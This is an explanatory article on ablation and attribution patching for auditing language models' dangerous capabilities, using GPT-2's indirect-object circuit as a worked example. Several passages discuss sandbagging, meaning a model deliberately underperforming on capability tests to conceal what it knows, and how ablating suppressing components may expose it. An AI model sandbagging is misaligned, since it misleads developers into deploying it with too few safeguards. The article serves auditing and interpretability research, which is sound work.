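# Choosing which components to ablate when auditing a model for dangerous capabilities

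## What it means to ablate a component, and why auditors do it

Ablation, in machine learning, means disabling one part of a trained model, running the model again on the same input and comparing the two results. The word comes from physiology, where experimenters remove a piece of tissue to learn what it did, and the reasoning is much the same. If a model answers chemistry questions correctly but stops doing so when someone disables one small part of it, that part was involved in producing the answers. It is harder to tell how much the part mattered and whether it does other things as well.

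Ablation interests people who audit AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Auditors usually test a model's behaviour by setting it tasks and grading the answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, argues that these tests may not reveal every dangerous behaviour and that evaluators should also look inside the model. Auditors can do this if they have access to the model itself, not just a chat window, and ablation is among the most direct ways.

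### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that much later work on ablation relies on, in which every layer reads from the "residual stream" and adds to it. At any depth, the stream at a given token is that token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Layers don't overwrite the stream, so a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

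Within a layer there are two stages. A set of attention heads works first, all in parallel and independently of one another, and then comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units known as neurons. Write x for the stream as it enters the layer, hⱼ for the output of head j, H for the number of heads and m for the output of the MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_H(x)

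x″ = x′ + m(x′)

and x″ is the input to the next layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last token into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then mixes what it read at those tokens according to the weights and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. When a head puts most of its weight on a single token, researchers say that it attends to that token. An MLP transforms the information already at each position and moves none between tokens.

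A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can change separately. It may be one head, one neuron, the whole output of a layer, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) identified by a second network trained for that purpose.

### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate head j is to replace its output hⱼ(x) with an uninformative value and let the rest of the model run as usual. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text, and the choice affects the result. Because heads only add to the stream, the ablation itself changes just one term of a sum. This affects the logits directly, since the head's output is one of the terms in the final stream, and indirectly through later heads and MLPs, which now receive different inputs and so compute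 different outputs.

Experimenters measure the effect of an ablation with a score, a single number computed from the model's output. The effect is the score in the normal run minus the score in the ablated run. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the score is the log-probability of "Rome". If zeroing one attention head lowers the score from −0.5 to −3, the effect of ablating that head is 2.5 on this prompt.

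The effect of 2.5 doesn't show what the component contributed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) observes that the activations on a prompt like "The Colosseum is in" represent several facts at once: that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states where something is. Ablation may do damage by destroying any of these. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks a contrast prompt that differs only in the feature under study, such as "The Louvre is in", and overwrites the activations in one prompt with those from the other. Whatever the two prompts share stays intact, so only components that deal with the difference between the landmarks should show an effect. A different contrast would find different components. Patching in activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro"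 locates where the model represents the language, and may leave the components that recall facts untouched.

The patch can go in either direction.

- Noising puts contrast values into the normal run. The experimenter runs "The Louvre is in", saves one head's output, inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether "Rome" loses ground to "Paris".
- Denoising puts normal values into the contrast run. The head's output from the Colosseum prompt goes into the Louvre run, and the experimenter checks whether "Rome" comes back.

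Many papers call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted". Noising is a form of ablation that takes the replacement value from the contrast prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring how much a component matters.

Noising and denoising test different things. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour when everything else is intact, whereas denoising tests whether restoring that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The contrast prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the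 completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head has no effect, because the neuron needs both words and "Peace" is still missing from the contrast prompt. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", since its saved output already contains the result of the head's work. An experimenter who only denoised would conclude that the neuron was the whole mechanism.

### What auditors use ablation to find out

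An auditor may ablate components to find out which ones carry a capability. If noising a component lowers the model's score on the dangerous task, that component is a candidate, and the auditor could, for example, have it monitored while the model is in service. However, Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports conclusions only about the kind of prompts used in the experiment. An attention head that matters for fifty questions about toxins may do something quite different when the model processes a novel or a tax return.

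Showing that an ablation removes a capability and nothing else takes more evidence. If ablating five heads brings a model's score on weapons questions down to chance, but its score on school biology falls just as far, the ablation has damaged the model's knowledge of biology, or perhaps its reading comprehension, and the auditor has learned little about weapons. To claim clean removal, the auditor therefore has to measure performance on both the target task and the abilities the developer wants to keep. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same aim as machine unlearning, the attempt to delete particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. They warn that capabilities may sit in large, overlapping mechanisms, in which case there may be no set of components that an editor could remove without side effects. At the time of their review, interpretability methods that unlearn by changing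 activations rather than weights had not yet produced competitive results.

Ablation can also raise a score, and in an audit this may be the most interesting outcome. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can have several explanations. The model may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but a clumsy prompt or an unfamiliar format fails to bring it out. It may also be sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a concealed capability could lead them to release it with too few. A capability can be concealed even if the model isn't scheming. A developer's shallow attempt at unlearning might hide a capability without deleting it, and a malicious developer could train a model to fail the test. In Taylor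 and colleagues' blinded exercise, evaluators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

If a component is suppressing a capability, ablating it should reveal the capability. A rise in correct answers far larger than guessing would explain is strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because deleting information is unlikely to teach a model chemistry. The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the auditor may have ablated the wrong component, or only one of several that can each suppress the answer on their own.

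### The running example: finding the indirect object

Methods for choosing components have to be tested on a case where the components that matter are already known, and the standard case is harmless. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus that of the subject ("John"). This measure ignores any component that raises both logits equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next. Over 100,000 examples,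 the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to 26 of them, which they call a circuit. They worked backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching that isolates the direct influence of one component on another. They first looked for the heads that most affected the logits directly, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. The table lists the classes of heads they found, with each head labelled by layer and then by position in the layer, counting from zero.

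| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" (the S is for subject) |
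| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

Together the heads carry out a procedure a person could follow: list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues also used evidence other than ablation to identify these roles. For the name movers, they took the model's representation of a name, passed it through the head's weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

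The negative name movers are a small, benign example of components that suppress a correct answer. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised each head separately, using contrast prompts with three unrelated names, the logit difference rose by 1.25 for head 10.7 and by 0.83 for head 11.10. Nothing about this result suggests concealment, and Wang and colleagues guess that the heads hedge the model's predictions to reduce the training loss from confident mistakes. But an auditor would run the same experiment to look for a suppressed capability.

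GPT-2 small is not a good stand-in for a modern system under audit. It is tiny by current standards, and IOI is a grammar task with one right answer. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, they found that some of the heads that drove its output did not attend to the names at all. The example is still useful because people mapped the mechanism by hand, ablating whole groups of heads as well as single ones, and later researchers can use that map to check rankings that take little compute to produce. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. However, the map covers only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

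### The cost of testing everything

Measuring the effect of each ablation typically takes a separate pass through the model. This hardly matters for single heads in GPT-2 small, but larger models have many more heads to test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. Testing each head on 200 prompts takes 204,800 patched runs. That is still feasible for one model and one capability, but an auditor who also wants to know at which token a head matters must repeat the tests for every position, which takes over four million runs if the prompts are 20 tokens long.

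There are far more of the smaller components. The same model's MLPs have 14,336 neurons per layer, or 458,752 in total, and testing each one on the same 200 prompts would take almost 92 million runs. The largest model in the family, with 405 billion parameters, has 16,128 heads, and each run takes many times as much compute.

Auditors can't ignore combinations of components, even though testing them takes far more runs than testing components one at a time. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP after the first left the model able to do the IOI task. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the mean logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. Someone who tested those MLPs only one at a time would have ruled them all out. But Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, which would take more than 100 million runs at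 200 prompts each, and it has over 178 million sets of three. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 67,108,864 subsets, so Wang and colleagues judged an exhaustive search intractable and tested samples instead.

So an auditor needs a way to choose which ablations to run. Sharkey and colleagues say the common approach is to estimate the effect of every patch from the model's gradients (the rates at which the score changes as each activation changes), then run real interventions only on the candidates with the largest estimated effects. They add that the estimate is only a first-order approximation, and that it is still unclear whether the existing methods, or the improvements on them, are accurate enough.

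## Choosing the unit, the score and the replacement value

To rank components, an auditor has to decide what counts as one component, which score measures the capability, and what value replaces an ablated component's output. Each choice can change the ranking. For example, an attention head can rank first with one replacement value and last with another.

### The unit

The table shows the usual candidates, with their numbers in Llama-3.1-8B.

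| Unit | Number | What an ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention stage or MLP | 64 | Everything that half of a layer adds to the stream |
| Attention head | 1,024 | Everything one head moves between tokens |
| Neuron | 458,752 | A varying amount of one fixed vector |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 1,048,576, with 32,768 per layer | A varying amount of one learned direction |
| Single direction | Unlimited | Whatever the activations contain along that line |

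A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, and the MLP adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. Ablating the neuron changes its activation. Some papers also use "neuron" for one coordinate of the MLP's output. That coordinate is a sum over all the neurons, so ablating it is a different intervention.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common source of learned features, rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

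x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The v's are the features. The f's measure how strongly each feature is present, and most of them are zero on any given input. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To ablate a feature, an experimenter changes its f and leaves the other terms unchanged. Part of a capability may be in ε, which no feature captures. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

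Single directions are the most selective unit. To ablate a direction d of length one, an experimenter subtracts (x · d)d from the activation x. There are infinitely many directions, so an experimenter can't rank them all and needs a way to find candidates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis, such as "the model stores the position of the correct answer here", and trains directions to change the answer as predicted when the experimenter swaps their contents between two prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested this hypothesis on school science questions in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over layers, swaps along DAS directions gave the predicted answer 76% of the time, compared with 63% for a selection of plain coordinates and 54% for SAE features. Because DAS needs a hypothesis, it is much less useful to an auditor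 who doesn't know what to look for.

Smaller units are worth the extra computation only if a capability depends on few of them. Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement ("The parents *are*", not "*is*"). They kept a chosen set of units intact, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 100 SAE features preserved most of the preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2 2B. Preserving half of it took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and around 50,000 in Gemma-2 2B. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error term was also counted as one unit despite being an entire vector.

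Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced most of this gap to the definition of a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. When they used the activations of the neurons themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, the sets became about 100 times smaller, and with a better estimate of effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That is about as few as with SAE features, and an auditor doesn't have to train a second network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

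Some learned features may duplicate individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using sparse features, and found a class of features that each track a single neuron. The other features varied between training runs, but they represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons did not.

The number of units behind a prediction also depends on how you count them. Some components raise the predicted token's logit and others lower it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that the standard count, which adds up absolute contributions, attributes one prediction to between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output). Most of these contributions cancel. Across 18 models, the negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net effect, and dividing by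 the net effect instead reduced the count to dozens. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, Oskin could keep only eight components at the position of the prediction, zero all the others there, and still get the same token.

Oskin's eight components are for one prediction, but an auditor needs a set that works for a whole capability. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how well sets carry over between examples, using six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects on each of 1,000 examples, then kept the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. This recurring set covered a median of 88.6% of an example's own top units when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

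Neurons did better on a different test, in which Li and Subramani compared how much a task's accuracy fell when they zeroed its own set with how much it fell when they zeroed the sets for other tasks. With heads and MLPs, zeroing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the others did. With neurons the difference was 29.4 points, although zeroing the neuron set for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. SAE features, which they tried only in Gemma-2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

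An auditor who ablates heads and MLPs will probably find units that matter for most questions about toxins, but ablating them may damage arithmetic just as badly. Ablating neurons is more likely to remove one capability and little else, but neurons chosen using fifty questions may not matter for the next fifty. Li and Subramani did not test tasks that require long answers or several steps, so it is unclear whether this trade-off holds for the capabilities that worry auditors most.

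### The score

Many evaluations of dangerous capabilities are scored as pass or fail. For example, an agent runs two hundred commands and either breaks into the test server or doesn't. This kind of score is poorly suited to computing gradients, which requires a number that changes smoothly with the activations. A tiny change to one activation will usually leave every command the same, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. If the change does alter a command, the score may jump from fail to pass, and the gradient is undefined there.

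Auditors therefore rank components with a proxy. For multiple-choice tests, they usually use the log-probability of the correct answer, as Li and Subramani did. This score depends on everything the model needs to print the right letter, including the ability to handle multiple-choice questions at all. Mueller and colleagues isolate that ability with questions like "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four lettered options. Gemma-2 2B answers all of these correctly, while GPT-2 small gets only 6% right, well below chance. Since each question states its own answer, these errors suggest trouble with the format rather than missing knowledge. If ablating a head hurts the box questions as much as the toxin questions, the head probably helps the model choose a letter rather than recall facts about toxins.

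The contrast prompt can make this problem worse. For science questions, Li and Subramani made contrast prompts by shuffling the answer options, which changed the correct letter but not the question. Answering either prompt takes the same scientific knowledge, so patching between them will mostly find the components that track the position of the correct option. An auditor interested in the scientific knowledge would need a contrast prompt that changes the question.

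For free-form answers and agent runs, the auditor can use the logit difference at a decisive token. Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent opens the right one of two files. The auditor fixes the transcript up to that choice and subtracts the logit of the wrong file name from that of the right one. This score takes little compute and is differentiable, but it measures only one step. It misses components that help the agent plan earlier or recover from a mistake, and it doesn't account for other ways of reaching the goal.

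The logit difference can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes completely. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5, the wrong one 3, and the first word of a refusal 0. After an ablation, the values are 2, 0 and 9. The logit difference is 2 in both cases, yet the model has gone from answering to refusing. The log-probability of the right answer falls from −0.13 to −7.0 (if these are the only three tokens). But it would also fall if the model merely began its reply with "The answer is" instead of the bare letter, so it is worth computing both scores and reading some of the outputs.

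If there is no obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted, an auditor can use the sum of the five highest logits, as Arora and colleagues did in one experiment. That score depends on the tokens the model is most likely to write next. On a prompt that the model refuses, it would rank components by their role in the refusal, not by their role in the knowledge the auditor is testing for.

Reward models, which developers train to grade other models' answers, need no proxy because their output is already a single differentiable number. Even so, Nadaf (2026) found in *reward-lens* that each component's direct contribution to the grade did not predict the effect of patching it. The average rank correlations in two reward models were −0.256 and −0.027. Even a score that needs no proxy can therefore rank components incorrectly, and a proxy may also measure the wrong thing. It is best to use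 the proxy only to choose candidates, then run the full evaluation on the few ranked highest.

### Averaging over prompts

To rank components, the auditor has to combine each component's effects on many prompts into one number. Suppose one head always pushes the model towards "yes", which helps when the right answer is "yes" and hurts when it is "no". A second head helps a little on every prompt.

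| | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Head A's effects average to zero, although it has the larger effect on both prompts. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't help, since the effects have already cancelled. Marks and colleagues use this order, averaging the signed effects over examples and then keeping the units whose average is large in absolute value. On text without a fixed template, they also sum effects over token positions before averaging, so effects can cancel within a single prompt.

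Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation, but it also stops random noise from averaging out, so a component with no real effect still gets a positive score. It also removes the sign, which can hint that a component might be suppressing the capability. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark makes a related distinction, with one measure for methods that find components that help with the task and another for methods that find components with any strong effect, helpful or harmful. An auditor could likewise keep two lists, one ranked by signed average and one by average absolute value, and look closely at any component that ranks high on only one of them.

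### The replacement value

Let a(x) be a component's normal output on prompt x, and let v be the value that replaces it. Four choices of v work for any task, given a set of prompts D:

- Zero ablation: v = 0.
- Mean ablation: v = E[a(x′)], the average output over prompts x′ from D.
- Resample ablation: v = a(x′), the output on one prompt x′ drawn at random from D, independently of x.
- Optimal ablation: v = a\*, the constant that disturbs the model least. Write M(x) for the model's normal output probabilities, M(x; v) for its output with the component held at v, and L for a measure of the distance between the two. Then a\* = argmin over v of E[L(M(x; v), M(x))].

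Noising, a fifth option, sets v = a(x_c), where x_c is the contrast prompt for x. (Denoising can produce a different ranking, because it tests each component with the others in their contrast state.) Contrast prompts are easy to write for IOI, where the experimenter only swaps names. The matched contrast for "plan a network intrusion" is much less clear, so auditors will often have to choose among the other four options.

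An unnatural replacement can break the model even if the component carries no information about the prompt. Suppose a head adds the same vector, of length 8, on every prompt, and the rest of the stream has length 6 and lies at right angles to it. The whole stream then has length √(8² + 6²) = 10. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the informative part arrives with a strength of 6/10, or 0.6. If the experimenter zeroes the head, only the informative part is left, and it arrives with a strength of 1. This is two-thirds stronger than later components usually receive, and the score may collapse as a result. The experimenter could easily conclude that the head was important for the task.

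Researchers call activations like these off-distribution, meaning the model does not produce them in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that several common interventions cause them. They are often harmless, because later layers do not respond to the difference. But they can also activate dormant pathways, so that an intervention has the expected effect through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Nadaf's software flags patched activations that are unusually far from normal ones and treats those with large effects as suspect. However, distance alone cannot show whether an intervention works for the right reason, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth about which interventions do.

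### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the component carried about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. This may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with the other components and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

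They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite. The component really does produce the inserted value on the other input, so realistic values do not rule out spoofing.

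Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all choose the replacement value v without looking at the prompt x, so they all delete everything the component contributed about the prompt. Any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. No method that ignores x can do less damage on average than a\*, the constant used in optimal ablation, because the expected loss for a random v is an average over its possible values, and that average cannot be lower than the loss at the best single value. Optimal ablation therefore comes closest to measuring deletion alone, though some spoofing may remain if every possible value conveys information to the later layers.

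Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP in turn. Their reference was ablation with contrast prompts, which had random names in place of the original ones.

| Replacement | Average loss from ablating one component | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
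| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Contrast prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Li and Janson's reasoning implies that most of the loss from zero-ablating a typical component comes from spoofing. The rank correlations are weaker evidence, since contrast prompts are not ground truth either.

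Li and Janson also used the hand-made map of the IOI circuit as a check, this time ablating everything outside it. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that a search found had 29% less loss than the map. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson think it more likely that spoofing inflated the map's losses under those methods than that the people who made the map missed a great deal.

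The main practical objection is the compute required, because finding a\* takes a separate optimisation for each component. Mueller and colleagues found this intractable for larger models and learned the constants by a method that needs less compute. On their benchmark, rankings made with these constants did about as well as rankings made with means, and rankings made with contrast prompts did better than both. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the errors were 0.30, 0.29 and 0.03 respectively (zero is perfect, and random rankings scored 0.75). However, the benchmark also uses contrast prompts to test the rankings, and Mueller and colleagues expected that to favour rankings made the same way.

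In some models the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and for heads and MLPs the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with those from zeroing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports similar drops from both methods when ablating five arithmetic heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the methods agree when average activations are close to zero. This was the case in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models tested, where the correlations between the two methods were at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where average activations were often not close to zero, the correlation was only 0.541. An auditor can compute the averages in advance to see whether the choice is likely to matter.

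The replacement value also affects which ranking method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient methods that did well with contrast-prompt values did much worse when the final test zeroed components instead. An auditor should therefore estimate effects using the same replacement value as the real ablations.

### One head, two ranks

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose three heads add the amounts below directly to the score, and the rest of the model does not react. The effect of an ablation is then the head's contribution minus the replacement value. The last two columns give the average size of that effect over the two prompts.

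| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Head P ranks first under zero ablation and last under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model's score depends heavily on P's average output but hardly at all on how that output varies between prompts.

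Now suppose P contributes −2.1 and −1.9 instead, pushing down the right answer to every question in the audit. Zeroing P raises the score by 2 on average and exposes the suppression. Replacing P's output with its mean over the audit questions, −2.0, leaves the suppression in place. Optimal ablation would probably do the same, because it uses the constant that best preserves the model's normal output, which here is the suppressed one. An auditor who suspects a hidden capability could take the mean over ordinary text, where P may have nothing to suppress, or use zero ablation and accept that some of the heads it ranks highly will be false alarms.

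## Ranking every component with one gradient

Attribution patching is the usual way to estimate ablation effects from the gradient of the score, and it gives estimates for every component on a prompt at once. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work begun at Anthropic.

### From a patch to a gradient

Take one prompt and one component. Let a be the component's activation on that prompt, and let M(a) be the score as a function of that activation alone. Suppose an ablation replaces a with a′, and write d = a′ − a for the change. The true effect is

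Δ = M(a + d) − M(a)

Papers on the method subtract in this order, so an ablation that lowers the score has a negative effect. Finding M(a + d) exactly takes a run of the model. If d is small, calculus gives an approximation:

M(a + d) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · d

The gradient ∇M(a) has one entry for each coordinate of a, namely the rate at which the score changes as that coordinate changes. The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the estimate:

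Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · d

The estimate is exact if the slope of the score stays the same all the way from a to a′, and it becomes less accurate the more the slope changes along that path.

The replacement a′ can come from a contrast prompt, but the formula also works for other kinds of ablation. For zero ablation, d = −a, and for mean ablation, d is the mean minus a.

Attribution patching is fast because one calculation supplies the gradients for all components. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, starts from the score and works back through the layers, computing how the score responds to each activation. Training uses these gradients only to compute the gradients of the weights, but attribution patching saves them. Each gradient accounts for every route from the component to the output, including indirect ones through later heads and MLPs.

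### The procedure

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save every activation. Zero ablation doesn't need this step.
2. Run the model on the normal prompt, save every activation and compute the score.
3. Run backpropagation from that score and save the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the normal activation from the replacement, multiply by the gradient coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.
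5. Repeat for the other prompts and average.
6. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and ablate the highest-ranked ones for real.

In step 4, Li and Subramani sum the products over all token positions and over the coordinates of a head's output, which estimates the effect of patching the head at every position at once. Keeping the positions separate prevents effects at different tokens from cancelling and takes no extra runs. In step 5, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, so effects from different pairs can't cancel.

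### An example with three components

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and z is the logit difference (right minus wrong). The score is the log-probability of the right answer, −log(1 + e^(−z)). On the normal run z = 2, so the score is −0.127, and its slope at that point is 0.119 per unit of z.

Three components, A, B and C, affect z. Each unit of A's output raises z by 1, each unit of B's raises it by 0.5, and each unit of C's lowers it by 1. The ablation changes A's and B's outputs by −3 each and C's by −1.

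| Component | Change d | Gradient | Estimate | z after ablation | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.119 | −0.358 | −1 | −1.186 |
| B | −3 | 0.060 | −0.179 | 0.5 | −0.347 |
| C | −1 | −0.119 | +0.119 | 3 | +0.078 |

The estimates rank the components correctly (A, B, C) and have the right signs, but their sizes are inaccurate. The estimate for A is less than a third of the true effect, and the one for C is about one and a half times too large. The changes alone would not separate A from B, and the gradients alone would give A and C the same importance.

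The estimates still rank the three ablations correctly because each ablation changes the score only through z, and the score always rises with z. If the score were z itself, the estimates would be exact. A real model has many other sources of curvature, so choosing a more linear score helps less. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the typical error was 41% when the score was the log-probability and 33% when it was the raw logit.

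### Cost

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so steps 1 to 4 take about as much as four forward passes. The number of components hardly changes this total, since each one adds only a short multiplication. The table compares the computation needed for Llama-3.1-8B with 200 prompts, measured in forward passes.

| Components | Patching each one | Attribution patching |
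|---|---|---|
| Heads | 204,800 | 800 |
| Heads at each of 20 tokens | 4,096,000 | 800 |
| Neurons | 91,750,400 | 800 |

The gap widens with longer prompts if the auditor wants separate results for each token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda estimates the speedup at about 30,000 times for heads at each position in GPT-2 XL with 100-token prompts.

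He also concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because an experimenter could patch whole layers first and then split up only those that matter. The full procedure includes real ablations too. If the auditor checks the top 100 heads on all 200 prompts, that adds 20,000 runs to the 800, so nearly all the computation goes into checking. The total is still about a tenth of the computation needed to patch every head.

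### From components to edges

The same method can rank edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Patching an edge changes what the later component receives from the earlier one without changing what any other component receives from the earlier one. This can show, for instance, that a head matters mainly because of how one later head uses its output.

There are many more edges than components. A head takes three inputs from the residual stream: queries and keys, which determine its attention weights, and values, which are the content it moves. Each input has an edge from every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs but 32,491 edges, including those from the token vectors and to the output.

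Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, rank them all with a method called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

Δ̂(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where u and u′ are the earlier component's outputs on the normal and contrast prompts. One backward pass is again enough, because the input of v is a sum of earlier outputs. Adding a small amount to any term of a sum changes the total by the same amount, so every edge into v shares one gradient. (The model also rescales the stream before v reads it, and Nanda treats the scaling factor as fixed.) What remains is one dot product per edge. Zhang and Wang scored all the edges of GPT-2 small in 1.6 seconds on one graphics card, using 100 examples. Patching them one by one would have taken over three million runs.

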